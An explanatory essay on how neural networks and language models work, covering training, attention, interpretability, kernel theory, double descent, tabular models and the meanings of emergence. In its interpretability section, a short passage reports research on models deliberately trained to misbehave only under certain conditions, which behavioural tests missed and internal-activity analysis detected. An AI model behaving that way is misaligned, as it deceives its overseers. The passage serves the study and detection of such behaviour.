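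*Gradient descent* then moves every parameter a small step downhill:

new value = old value − *η* × slope,

where *η* is a small number that the developer chooses. With *η* = 0.01, the weight on *h*₁ goes from 1 to 0.96, the weight on *h*₂ from −1 to −1.02, and the other six parameters each move by 0.02. The output with both switches up falls from 1 to 0.78, which is an improvement. But the output with one switch up, which was correct, falls from 1 to 0.88. Over all four cases the total loss still drops, from 1 to about 0.64. To limit this kind of interference, programs usually average the slopes over a batch of examples before each step.

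Training doesn't always succeed. If the random starting values make both hidden sums negative in all four cases, both units output 0 every time. Every slope is then 0, so the parameters never change.

### Why two runs can give different models

Swapping the two hidden units in the finished lamp network, along with their weights, reorders the parameters but doesn't change the function the network computes. Both settings of the parameters therefore have a loss of 0. If the loss were convex, the setting halfway between them would also have a loss of 0. At that halfway point, both hidden units compute max(0, *a* + *b* − 0.5) and both output weights are −0.5. The network outputs 0 with no switch up, −0.5 with one and −1.5 with two, for a total loss of 6.75. The loss is therefore not convex, and the guarantee for linear and logistic regression doesn't apply.

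Swaps of this kind are harmless in themselves, although there are a great many of them. A layer of 1,000 units has more possible orders than a 2,500-digit number could count. The solutions that matter more are those that compute different functions. Here is another network with two hidden units:

*h*₁ = max(0, *a* − *b*)
*h*₂ = max(0, *b* − *a*)
output = *h*₁ + *h*₂

It also gets all four cases right, but it compares the switches instead of counting them. If we replace the switches with dimmers and set both halfway, so that *a* = *b* = 0.5, the first network outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. The training data contain no dimmers, so they favour neither answer. Which network a developer gets depends on the random starting values and, in larger projects, on the order of the training examples.

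As with a random forest, fixing the seed makes a training run repeatable, at least on the same hardware and software, but the run is still just as arbitrary. The two lamp networks would get identical scores on any test data made up of ordinary switches, because they disagree only on inputs unlike anything in training.

### Feature learning

The lamp data had two columns, *a* and *b*. Neither recorded whether both switches were up, but the first network's second unit detects this. In a linear model or a kernel machine, a person would have to supply that column or choose a kernel that implies it, but a network can form it during training. Researchers call this *feature learning*. The last layer is often just a linear or logistic regression on the features that the earlier layers produce.

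Feature learning matters most when each raw input means little on its own, as with the pixels of a photograph. Barez and colleagues describe how, in 2014, Zeiler and Fergus inspected AlexNet, a network that classified images. Its early layers detected edges, and deeper layers responded to increasingly complex patterns. The developers had supplied labelled pictures but hadn't programmed the network to detect edges, so ordinary training can produce features well beyond the inputs that people chose. Some very wide networks, however, barely change their features during training and behave like kernel machines.

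Developers of a typical credit model control what information it can use by choosing its columns. Feature learning also weakens this kind of control, because a developer who trains a network on pixels knows only that its features will be some function of the pixels.

### How a language model processes text

A language model receives text as *tokens*, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of "highest", which a program might split into "high" and "est". For each token in its vocabulary, the model stores a list of numbers called an *embedding*. These numbers are parameters too. Training tends to give similar embeddings to words that appear in similar contexts, such as "coffee" and "tea", which both appear near "drink" and "brew".

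One embedding per word isn't enough, because a river bank and a savings bank share a word. Nearly all current language models deal with this through *attention*, the central operation of the *transformer*, a kind of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. For every token, the model multiplies the current list of numbers by three learned tables of weights. This produces a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. Roughly speaking, the query describes what the token needs from its context, the key describes what a token has to offer, and the value is what it passes on. The weight that a token with query *q* gives to token *j* is

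*αⱼ* = exp(*q*·*kⱼ*/√*d*) / Σ exp(*q*·*kᵢ*/√*d*),

where *d* is the length of the keys and the sum runs over all the tokens available. The weights add up to 1, and the result is the weighted average Σ *αⱼvⱼ*.

If each word in "The swimmer sat on the river bank" is one token, the query of "bank" might have a scaled score *q*·*k*/√*d* of 2 for "river", 1 for "bank" itself and 0 for the other five words. "River" would then get a weight of 49%, "bank" 18% and the rest about 7% each, so the new description of "bank" would draw heavily on "river". The calculation is a little like a nearest-neighbours vote, except that training determines what counts as near.

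In models that write text, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. In "I went to the bank to withdraw money", the description of "bank" can't use "money", though the description of "money" can use "bank". Each attention layer has several heads, which do the attention calculation in parallel with different weights. One head can link a pronoun to a name while another links a verb to its subject. An ordinary layer of units then processes each token separately. A transformer stacks many pairs of attention and ordinary layers. The smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, had 12 pairs. After the last pair, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

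### The stages of training

*Pretraining* comes first and uses the most text. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if *p* was 50%, and 4.6 if it was 1%. This is the logistic regression loss, extended from two outcomes to tens of thousands. Van Duijn and colleagues report that SmolLM3, a small open model, was trained on 11.2 trillion tokens in three stages with different mixes of web pages, mathematics and code.

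The result is a *base model*, which continues text. If someone types a question, the model may well continue with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Developers then train it further on a much smaller set of instructions paired with good answers. This stage can use the same loss function as before, with only the data changed.

Reinforcement learning comes next. In one version, people compare answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to write answers that the second network scores highly. In another version, used for mathematics and programming, a program checks the answers and gives the reward. In a common method, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and the training compares their scores. If two out of eight solutions are correct, training makes the steps in those two more likely and the steps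 in the other six less likely. The checker may look only at the final answer, in which case the training doesn't specify how the model should reach it.

Researchers don't agree on what each stage of training contributes. Van Duijn and colleagues list as an open question whether a model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining and mainly learns to present it usefully in the later stages.

### Learning without changing the parameters

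After training, a language model can still pick up a task from its prompt. If the prompt gives a few English words with their French translations, then another English word, the model will usually supply the French. This is *in-context learning*, in which examples in the prompt improve performance on a task while the parameters stay the same. It satisfies Mitchell's definition of learning, which doesn't mention parameters, but the effect disappears once the examples are no longer in the model's input.

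Van Duijn and colleagues describe in-context learning as emerging in models with more than hundreds of billions of parameters. That threshold is too high, at least for simple forms of it. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), researchers traced in-context learning in small models to attention heads called induction heads. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again, an induction head finds the earlier "Mrs", picks up the token that followed it and makes "Dursley" more likely to come next. Networks tend to learn this procedure rather abruptly during training, without anyone programming it. Induction heads may also account for most in-context learning in large models, though the survey describes this as a hypothesis.

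### "Discovered, not designed"

A language model's developers design its architecture, which is the number and kind of layers and how they connect. They also choose the training data and the objective, which includes the next-token loss and any later rewards. Training sets the parameter values, which give the model its abilities and the internal procedures behind them. For example, training produces induction heads and determines whether a model counts switches or compares them.

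An explainer by CSET, a technology and security research centre at Georgetown University, describes a new model's abilities as "discovered, not designed". Programmers specify a general method of learning from data. The model then learns facts, such as that apples grow on trees, and rules, such as that the verb "bring" needs an object, without programmers entering them. For this reason, CSET calls every ability and internal property of a network emergent, though the word has other meanings in writing about AI.

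Developers who add a lot of code to the training data expect a model that can program, and they usually get one. They then test it to find out how well it programs, where it fails and what else it can do. Some of these discoveries come late. For example, CSET notes that asking a finished model to think step by step can make it much better at mathematics, with no further training.

The phrase also partly fits simpler models. Nobody designed the bank's cut-off of three late payments, but the bank had chosen the form of the rule and knew that only a number was left to find. With a transformer, someone who knows the form can predict very little about what the model will do with a given sentence.

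### What researchers can read inside a network

A developer can look up every parameter in a network and record the output of every unit. For the two lamp networks, this is enough to see that one counts and the other compares. But in a model with billions of parameters, it is hard to tell what the numbers mean. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out the procedures inside trained networks from their parameters and internal activity.

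Interpretability researchers call a network's units neurons, and they began by asking what each neuron responds to. Many seemed to respond to several unrelated things. A popular explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping combinations of neurons. From about 2023, researchers trained separate small networks, called sparse autoencoders, to split these combinations into "features" with a single meaning each. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how the early optimism faded in 2024 and 2025. Different teams got different features from the same model. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might turn out to respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text. For practical jobs such as lie detection, simpler methods generally did at least as well as sparse autoencoders.

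In 2026 some researchers returned to studying single neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that explaining a model's computations takes no more neurons from its ordinary layers than autoencoder features. In October, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire went further in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had worked on a 2023 OpenAI project that interpreted only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Using newer AI tools, he now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

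Cammarata's best example comes from an older image network, in which one neuron responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He noticed that the neuron also responds to foxes and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, and concluded that it detects a pointed shape. For years, people had cited this neuron as proof that networks mix concepts arbitrarily. In language models he found neurons that seem to have branched out from one meaning to related ones. One responds to the letters "iy", to "diy" and to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

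Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a much newer language model, about 90% of neuron poles have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. (A neuron's activity can go above or below zero, and he counts each direction as a separate pole.) thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns that the rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't compare like with like. The GPT-2 XL figures at least concern the same model, and with a sample of 500 the sampling error is only about four percentage points. Their weak point is the judgement of what counts as one meaning, since the share will be high if "iy" and "do it yourself" count as one. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition is too loose. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the Qwen audit preliminary.

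Nanda's other objection would apply even if all the labels were correct. A neuron with a harmless meaning can contribute to something quite different when it acts together with others. In the first lamp network, *h*₁ counts the switches that are up. That description is perfect, but nobody could tell from it alone that the network outputs 0 when both switches are up.

Working out how the parts combine is much slower, even in small networks. Barez and colleagues describe research on networks trained on group operations, a kind of generalised arithmetic. In 2023 one team proposed an explanation of the procedure such networks learn. In 2024 another team argued that this explanation was incomplete and offered a different one. In 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete and proposed a broader account covering the two. These networks were far smaller than any commercial language model.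 *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) points out that researchers also lack a shared formal definition of the "mechanistic description" they are looking for. Why particular mechanisms form remains largely an open question.

Such partial knowledge can still be useful. Barez and colleagues describe work in which researchers deliberately trained models to behave badly only in certain circumstances. Standard behavioural tests missed the problem, but a later team detected it from the models' internal activity. Researchers can also shift a model's activity in a chosen direction to change its tone or make it refuse more often, though these adjustments often work less well on inputs unlike those used to find them.

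It is much harder to show that something is absent from a network. Many methods study a simplified copy of the model, which can give the same outputs by a different procedure, as the two lamp networks do. Others examine only some of the connections. Barez and colleagues therefore advise against reporting that a model has no mechanism for deception. A team that examined the tenth of connections with the highest estimated influence should say that it found no such mechanism among them.

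## Where the boundary between the two is unclear

Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, is also a neural network with a single unit. A kernel machine can also be described as a network, because its prediction is a constant plus a weighted sum of similarities to the training cases, which amounts to one hidden layer with one unit per training case. Domingos (2020) points out in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* that a kernel machine with a Gaussian kernel is also called a radial basis function network.

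These examples are simple, and any hidden layers they have are fixed in advance. Conversely, some very large networks become kernel machines when developers train them in the ordinary way.

### Very wide networks as kernel machines

In the training step worked out earlier for the lamp network, a correction for the case with both switches up lowered the output there by 0.22. It also lowered the output with one switch up by 0.12, because the two cases share parameters. The *tangent kernel* measures how strongly a correction for one case affects another:

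*K*(*x*, *z*) = ∇*f*(*x*)·∇*f*(*z*),

where ∇*f*(*x*) lists the slopes of the output with respect to every parameter when the input is *x*. A small step of gradient descent on case *z* changes the output for *x* by about

−*η* × (slope of the loss with respect to the output for *z*) × *K*(*x*, *z*).

In the lamp network, the kernel is 11 for the case with both switches up paired with itself, and 6 for that case paired with one where a single switch is up. The value 6 depends on counting the second hidden unit as active, since that unit is exactly at its threshold when one switch is up. With a step size of 0.01 and a loss slope of 2, the formula gives −0.22 and −0.12, as before.

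Each step therefore adds a weighted similarity to a training case, like a term in a kernel machine. Unlike in an ordinary kernel machine, the kernel changes during training, because the slopes depend on the parameters. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that this change disappears as the hidden layers become infinitely wide. With suitable scaling, the slope for each weight in a layer of *n* units is roughly 1/√*n*. To change the output by 1, each of *n* weights has to move by only about 1/√*n*, since *n* × 1/√*n* × 1/√*n* = 1. That is a tenth with 100 units and a thousandth with a million. In a very wide layer the weights barely move, so the slopes barely change and the kernel stays close to its starting value.

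Training an infinitely wide network of this kind is the same as training a kernel machine. The number of layers, the function *g* and the spread of the random starting values determine the kernel before any data is used. The loss is convex in the function that the network computes, though not in the parameters, so training no longer gets stuck in a poor local minimum. Two runs can still give different outputs on new inputs, because each starts from a different random function.

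Domingos extended the argument to networks of any width, and to every other model that learns by gradient descent. The finished model is the starting model plus all the small changes made during training. Adding them up gives

*f*(*x*) = *b* + Σ *aᵢ K*(*x*, *xᵢ*),

where *K* is now the *path kernel*, the tangent kernel added up over the whole course of training. He concludes that a network's weights are a blend of its training examples. In his view this casts doubt on the idea that deep learning discovers new features, since it uses only the slopes of a function that people chose in advance.

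The theorem supports much less than that. In an ordinary kernel machine, *b* and the weights *aᵢ* are the same for every input, but Domingos notes that his depend on *x*. Almost any function fits the formula if the weights can change with the input. With a single training case, for example, *a*₁ could be set to (*f*(*x*) − *b*)/*K*(*x*, *x*₁). The path kernel also depends on the route the parameters took during training, which depends on the data, so the network's feature learning is contained in the kernel. The theorem also assumes infinitely small steps, and Domingos leaves open how well it holds for larger ones.

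### Feature learning on both sides

Yang and Hu (2020) proved in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* that an infinitely wide network either learns features or behaves as a kernel method with a fixed kernel, but not both. Their proof covers a broad family of ways to scale the starting weights and step size with width. They compared the two kinds of network on Word2Vec, a method that learns word embeddings from text. The embeddings of American cities and states separated into two groups in the feature-learning network but stayed essentially random in the kernel version. The feature-learning network also performed better than both the kernel version and networks of finite width.

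Real networks have finite width, so their tangent kernels do change, and *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) therefore concludes that these networks are not kernel methods. How much this matters depends on the network. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee et al., 2020) reports experiments in which kernel methods performed better than ordinary fully connected networks but worse than convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image.

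Some researchers doubt that feature learning explains such gaps. *Infinite Width Models That Work* (2024) argues that an infinitely wide layer of random features already contains everything the last layer could need, and reports closing the gap with a different training rule that keeps the kernel form. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) disputes the premise that features stay fixed at infinite width. It argues that each unit's contribution shrinks toward zero as the layer widens, but the contributions add up, so the features evolve under a suitable definition.

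Kernel machines can also learn features without a neural network. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) describes the *recursive feature machine*. This method fits a kernel machine, measures which directions in the input its predictions respond to most, stretches the distances along those directions, and fits again. In the nearest-neighbours example, the prediction for an applicant changed when the bank recorded income in different units. A recursive feature machine adjusts the scale of the inputs itself. If the first fit responds strongly to late payments and hardly to income, the second gives differences in late payments more weight. *xRFM* (2025) adds a decision tree, which divides the table into groups so that the method can learn different features for each.

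### Three effects once thought peculiar to deep learning

Textbooks have long warned that a model with no errors on its training data has probably overfitted. Large neural networks seemed to break this rule in three ways.

*Overparametrisation* means that a model has more parameters than training cases, and many such networks generalise well. In *benign overfitting*, a model can fit pure noise perfectly but still generalises when the data contain a real pattern. In 2016 Zhang and colleagues showed that image networks could fit randomly assigned labels, and that networks of the same kind did well on new images after training on the true labels. In *double descent*, the error on test data first falls as developers add parameters, then rises around the point where the model can just fit every training case, and then falls again.

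Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that much simpler models show all three effects. His main example is a polynomial,

*f*(*x*) = *w*₀ + *w*₁*x* + *w*₂*x*² + … + *w*_J*x*^J,

whose order *J* can be much larger than the number of training cases. The loss is the usual penalty for errors plus

Σ *γ*^j *w*_j², with *γ* greater than 1,

so large coefficients cost more on higher powers.

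Suppose *γ* is 10, *J* is 15, and the training data are five points on the line *y* = *x*, at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. With 16 coefficients and five points, infinitely many polynomials fit perfectly. One is the line itself. Another is

*x* + 100*x*(*x*² − 0.25)(*x*² − 1),

because the second term is zero at all five points. Between the points it swings wildly, and at *x* = 0.75 it predicts −9.5. The errors don't favour either polynomial, but the penalty is 10 for the line and about a billion for the other. Training therefore ends up very close to the line.

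If the five outcomes are instead 1, −1, 1, −1 and 1, the polynomial 1 − 10.7*x*² + 10.7*x*⁴ passes through them, up to rounding, but its penalty is over a million. If the loss puts enough weight on errors, training will produce this fit despite the penalty. The same model can therefore fit an arbitrary zigzag and still fit a straight line when the data follow one, which is how Zhang's networks behaved.

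Wilson shows that a polynomial of order 150 can do this too. In his separate test on three problems, with training sets of various sizes, a penalised polynomial of order 15 always did at least as well as ordinary polynomials of order 2 and 15. He also reports a test in which a Gaussian process, a kernel method, fitted every label in a set of photographs, including some that were wrong. Its accuracy on new photographs declined only gradually as the share of wrong labels grew.

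### Double descent with four thermometers

Linear regression is enough to produce double descent. Suppose someone wants to combine the readings of four cheap thermometers into one good estimate. An accurate thermometer gave the true temperature on two training days and one test day. The readings are invented.

| Day | True temperature | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 10° | 12° | 9° | 11° | 8° |
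| Training | 20° | 19° | 16° | 22° | 21° |
| Test | 30° | 29° | 33° | 28° | 31° |

The model is a weighted sum of the readings, with no constant term. When several sets of weights fit both training days perfectly, gradient descent starting from zero finds the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

| Thermometers used | Weights | Largest training error | Prediction for the test day |
|---|---|---|---|
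| A | 0.99 | 1.9° | 28.7° |
| A, B | −0.95, 2.38 | 0° | 51.0° |
| A, B, C | −0.11, 0.27, 0.81 | 0° | 28.3° |
| A, B, C, D | 0.22, 0.20, 0.29, 0.30 | 0° | 30.3° |

With no thermometer, the best guess would be the training average of 15°, which is off by 15°. One thermometer reduces the error to 1.3°. With two thermometers and two training days, only one pair of weights fits the training data exactly despite the thermometers' errors. One of those weights is negative and the other is large, and the test error jumps to 21°. With four thermometers, many sets of weights fit exactly. The set with the smallest weights is close to a plain average, so the thermometers' errors largely cancel out.

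Wilson uses a similar example, in which each column is a noisy copy of the answer. He traces double descent to at least 1989 and notes that the 2019 paper that popularized it also reported it in random forests.

### Why a large model can still be simple

On this view, the number of parameters is a poor measure of how complex a model is. Wilson recommends looking at how far a trained model can be compressed. If a model takes *C* bits to store, in a format chosen before seeing the data, then with probability at least 1 − *δ*,

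true error rate ≤ training error rate + √[(*C* ln 2 + 2 ln *C* + ln(1/*δ*)) / 2*n*],

where *n* is the number of independent training cases. With 50,000 cases and *δ* = 0.05, a model that compresses to 1,000 bits has a true error rate at most about 8 percentage points above its training error rate. At 10,000 bits, the margin is 26 points. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula. Using bounds of this type, researchers showed in 2022 that a network with millions of parameters would misclassify at most 16.6% of images from a standard collection, with 95% confidence.

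After training, larger networks can often be compressed to a smaller size than smaller networks can. Wilson calls the reason an open question. One suggestion is that simple solutions take up a larger share of the possible parameter settings as a network grows. In support of this, he cites an experiment in which researchers drew parameters at random until a network fit its training data. The resulting networks generalised about as well as ones trained by gradient descent.

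Simple models that show the same effects as neural networks don't necessarily explain them in networks. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) reports that kernel methods that fit their training data exactly can't generalise when the number of inputs is fixed. With many inputs, they generally do no better than kernel methods with a penalty. The paper suggests that kernel regression may therefore be the wrong tool for explaining benign overfitting in networks. Wilson acknowledges that networks favour simple solutions in a different way from his polynomial, but his examples show that none of the three effects, by itself, sets neural networks apart.

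### What remains distinctive

Wilson lists several properties that are relatively distinctive of neural networks, though not all are unique to them. The first is feature learning. Suppose a program has to judge which way a face is turned. Photographs of two people facing the same way can differ in almost every pixel, so measuring similarity by pixels is of little use. A network can learn a representation in which the two photographs are close together. It can then judge angles unlike any in its training data, whereas a method that compares pixels would need examples of nearby angles.

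The second property is *mode connectivity*. Two training runs usually end with different parameters, and the parameters halfway between them may work badly, as happened with the lamp network when its two hidden units swapped places. But researchers have found that in large networks a curved path often joins two such solutions, with almost no training loss anywhere along it.

A lamp network with four hidden units shows how this can happen. Let two units count the switches and the other two compare them, and let the output be

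(1 − *t*) × (counting answer) + *t* × (comparing answer).

Both answers are right in all four training cases, so the loss is zero for every *t* from 0 to 1. With two dimmers set halfway, though, the output falls from 1 to 0 as *t* increases, so the models along the path give different outputs for new inputs.

The other two properties are relative universality and in-context learning. Developers once built separate kinds of network for images, text and tables, but transformers now handle all of them. A language model can forecast a series of numbers from its prompt about as well as some models built for forecasting. Simpler methods do something similar on a small scale. For example, a Gaussian process can use new cases to make predictions while its kernel stays the same. In Wilson's view, transformers differ in how many kinds of problem they can handle this way.

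### Neural networks and tables of data

Tables long seemed to be an exception to the success of neural networks. Boosted trees were the usual choice for a problem like the bank's, and in 2022 Grinsztajn and colleagues published a paper titled *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?*

That advantage had largely disappeared by 2025, when Erickson and colleagues compared 16 models on 51 datasets. CatBoost, a gradient boosting program, came first when they tuned each model and kept its best version. Neural networks took the lead when the team combined several tuned versions of each model. An ensemble of trees and networks beat every individual model, and the team called the contest between the two families a false dichotomy.

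TabPFN, a transformer that its developers train in advance on artificial data, performed best on small tables. A program generates a random diagram of causes in which, for example, income affects late payments and both affect default. It then creates a formula for each link, produces rows of data, and picks some variables as inputs and one as the answer. The network receives some rows with their answers and has to predict the hidden answers in the others. Gradient descent adjusts the network's parameters, and the process repeats with new tables. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report by the developer, Prior Labs, puts the training data at more than 8 trillion tokens, all synthetic.

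To use the finished network, a bank would give it past loans and new applicants in a single input. TabPFN-3 first turns each row into a list of numbers. Attention then lets the new rows draw on the loans with known outcomes, while the parameters stay fixed. To choose between categories, the last step takes a weighted vote,

*p* = Σ *αₙyₙ*,

where *yₙ* is 1 if loan *n* ended in default and 0 otherwise, and the attention weights *αₙ* add up to 1. For the applicant with an income of $58,000 and two late payments, the network might put a weight of 50% on loan 7, 30% on loan 8 and 20% on loan 6. The first two ended in default, so the predicted risk would be 80%. This is again like a nearest-neighbours vote, with a measure of similarity learned from artificial tables.

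Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3 won at least 80% of its comparisons with each of three leading boosted-tree programs on the benchmark of Erickson's team, even though those programs were tuned and ensembled. On 13 larger datasets with up to a million training rows, it beat boosted trees tuned for eight hours.

Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (September 2026) reports further gains. A version that uses extra computation on each table ranks first of 89 methods on the same benchmark. It beats RealMLP, also a neural network and the strongest method without such pretraining, in 96% of comparisons.

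These figures come from TabPFN's developers, and the public benchmarks aren't fully independent of them. Two members of Erickson's team helped to develop an earlier TabPFN, and a second benchmark, *Beyond IID* (2026), has four authors who work at Prior Labs, though its results don't all favour the company. *Beyond IID* covers 142 datasets, including many where a random split into training and test data would be misleading. Some of these test a model on hospitals or countries that were not in its training data, and others test it on data from a later period. Pretrained networks did well on tables with up to 100,000 rows, but tuned conventional models did better on larger tables and on unfamiliar groups.

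TabPFN-3.5 now leads that benchmark overall. Prior Labs acknowledges that tuned conventional networks still do better on the subsets with new groups, later dates or very large tables. However, on tables of up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matches the best of those networks for new groups and later dates.

### Systems that combine the two

Many working systems don't fit entirely into either category. Some companies need a familiar type of model for regulatory reasons, or one that can run quickly on an ordinary processor. Prior Labs offers these companies *distillation*, which here means training an ensemble of trees to reproduce TabPFN's predictions on a particular dataset. The resulting model contains no neural network, although its behaviour comes from one.

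A neural network can also supply the inputs to other methods. *Beyond IID* used a language model to turn each text entry into 32 numbers, which served as inputs to boosted trees and the other models. A person chose the text column, but a neural network produced the 32 features. This worked well for short texts, but an older method based on counting words usually gave better predictions for long ones.

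Another common combination is a language model that queries a database. If a manager asks a question about the bank's loans, the model writes a query, the database runs it, and the model puts the answer into a sentence. The weak point is translating the question into a query. If the manager asks about "low earners", the model has to pick a cut-off, and it may pick a different one next time. An analyst can read the query and check the cut-off without understanding the network that wrote it. The final sentence needs a separate check, because the model could misreport what the database returned.

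### Differences of kind and of degree

| Model | Who chooses the features? | Range of tasks | Can a person follow a prediction? | Same model from the same data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | People | One | Yes, with few columns | Yes, with rare exceptions |
| Random forest | People choose columns, training combines them | One | No | No |
| Recursive feature machine | People choose columns, training reweights and combines them | One | Partly | Yes, for given settings |
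| Lamp network | Training | One | Yes | No |
| TabPFN | People choose columns, pretraining determines how to combine them | Predictions from many kinds of table | No | No, if developers repeat the pretraining |
| Language model | Training | Very wide | Only in small part | No |

Methods that fix their features in advance differ in kind from methods that learn them from data, but this difference doesn't exactly separate neural networks from other methods. Recursive feature machines learn features without a neural network, and some infinitely wide networks don't learn them in the usual sense. Methods that learn features differ from each other in degree, and networks are especially good at learning them from images, sound and text.

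Methods differ only by degree in the range of tasks they can do, but the difference can be enormous. A nearest-neighbours program can start work on a new table immediately, as TabPFN can, though a person must choose its measure of similarity. Language models can translate, write programs and answer questions about a contract, and no method without a neural network comes close to that range.

Readability is also a matter of degree and depends more on a model's size than on its type, as the lamp network and the random forest show.

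Another difference in kind, which affects repeatability, is whether training has a single best solution or reaches one that depends on chance. The result depends on chance for most neural networks, as it does for random forests and k-means, but normally not for a one-unit network trained as logistic regression.

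## What is meant by emergent, non-linear and unpredictable

The word "emergent" came into AI from physics and philosophy, where it already had several meanings. Some fit almost any neural network, but also most random forests. Another fits only systems that have a simpler description, which makes them easier to predict. People who call a chatbot's behaviour emergent tend to mean nearly the opposite.

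### More is different

Scientists who discuss emergence often cite *More Is Different*, a short article by the physicist Philip Anderson (1972). Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that a scientist who knows those laws can use them to work out what large collections of particles will do. He argued that new properties appear at each level of complexity and that studying them takes new concepts, so psychology, for example, "is not applied biology".

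Anderson's article never uses the word "emergence". According to *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), he met the term later, through biologists who admired the article, and first used it in print in 1981. McKenzie calls a property emergent if the whole has it and the individual parts don't. Shininess is emergent, for example, because a piece of gold is shiny but a single gold atom isn't. Mass isn't emergent, because the mass of the whole is the sum of the masses of the parts.

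By this definition the lamp network has an emergent property, since it computes "exclusive or" (XOR) and neither of its hidden units can do that alone. The philosopher David Chalmers thinks such a definition is too broad. In *Varieties of Emergence* (Chalmers, 2002), he writes that file cabinets, decks of cards and XOR gates would all have many emergent properties under it.

### Strong and weak emergence

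Chalmers calls a phenomenon *strongly emergent* if nobody could deduce the truths about it from the truths about its parts, even in principle. C. D. Broad proposed a similar test in 1925, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*. Chalmers believes consciousness is the only clear case. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains still couldn't deduce what it is like to see red, and concludes that nature must contain extra laws that connect brains to experience. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, finds strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic". He notes that its defenders kept citing the same few papers, most of them about 25 years old by then.

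The outputs of a neural network are not strongly emergent. Anyone with the parameters, the input and enough time could calculate them by hand. CSET likewise says that strong emergence certainly doesn't apply to deep learning.

Bedau's alternative is *weak emergence*. A state of the whole is weakly emergent if it follows from the rules for the parts and the starting conditions, but the only way to derive it is to simulate the system, working through every step in order. His main example is John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of square cells, each either alive or dead. A live cell survives to the next step if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive.

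One pattern of five live cells, the *glider*, develops like this:

```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

At step 0 the top cell has only one live neighbour, so it dies. The dead cell under the middle of the row of three has three live neighbours, so it comes alive. After four steps the original shape is back, one cell further down and one to the right. The rule contains nothing about movement, but the glider travels across the grid as long as nothing gets in its way.

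The glider is the usual illustration of weak emergence, but a lone glider doesn't meet Bedau's definition. Working out four steps shows that it moves one cell diagonally, so after 4,000 steps it will have moved 1,000 cells. Predicting whether a random starting pattern will produce a glider is much harder. In one of Bedau's examples a glider is forming by step 26, and in another none has appeared by step 115. A different pattern of five cells, the R pentomino, spreads irregularly and produces gliders. It settles down after 1,103 steps, and as far as anyone knows, the only way to find that out is to run it.

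Chalmers uses "weakly emergent" more loosely, for anything deducible but unexpected, including gliders. His version depends on the observer, and in an older note that he reprints he calls emergence a psychological property. Bedau's version doesn't depend on the observer, because even a being with unlimited memory and speed would still have to go through the steps.

Bedau's test separates some machine learning methods from others, but it does not single out neural networks. Linear regression has a formula that gives the best coefficients directly. Nobody knows a formula for the parameters a large network will have after training, so developers have to train it to find out. K-means also has to be run to find its final groups, which depend on where the centres start. Strictly, weak emergence also requires that no shortcut exists, and nobody has shown this for the training of ordinary networks.

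### A shorter description that still predicts

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) sets a stricter test, which requires a new, shorter description of the whole system that still predicts its behaviour. For example, fluid dynamics predicts how water flows from a few quantities, such as mass and pressure, without tracking the position and momentum of every molecule. A system can meet this test without changing suddenly.

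The glider passes this test easily, because "one cell diagonally every four steps" replaces a long calculation about individual cells. The first thousand steps of the R pentomino seem to fail it, because nobody has a shorter description of them. Bedau's criterion gives the opposite results, because he looks for cases with no shortcut, while Krakauer and colleagues call something emergent because it has one.

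A system can still satisfy both definitions in different respects. Bedau points out that one can run many random starting patterns, measure how often gliders appear quickly, and derive a simple statistical law, even though the only way to learn what an individual pattern does is to run it.

The definition of emergence people use matters a good deal. McKenzie describes large systems of interacting parts as often resistant to control, whereas Krakauer and colleagues value emergence because it makes control possible. An engineer can design a bridge without quantum mechanics because the behaviour of steel can be described in its own terms. If a neural network were emergent in this sense, that would help anyone trying to predict or steer it.

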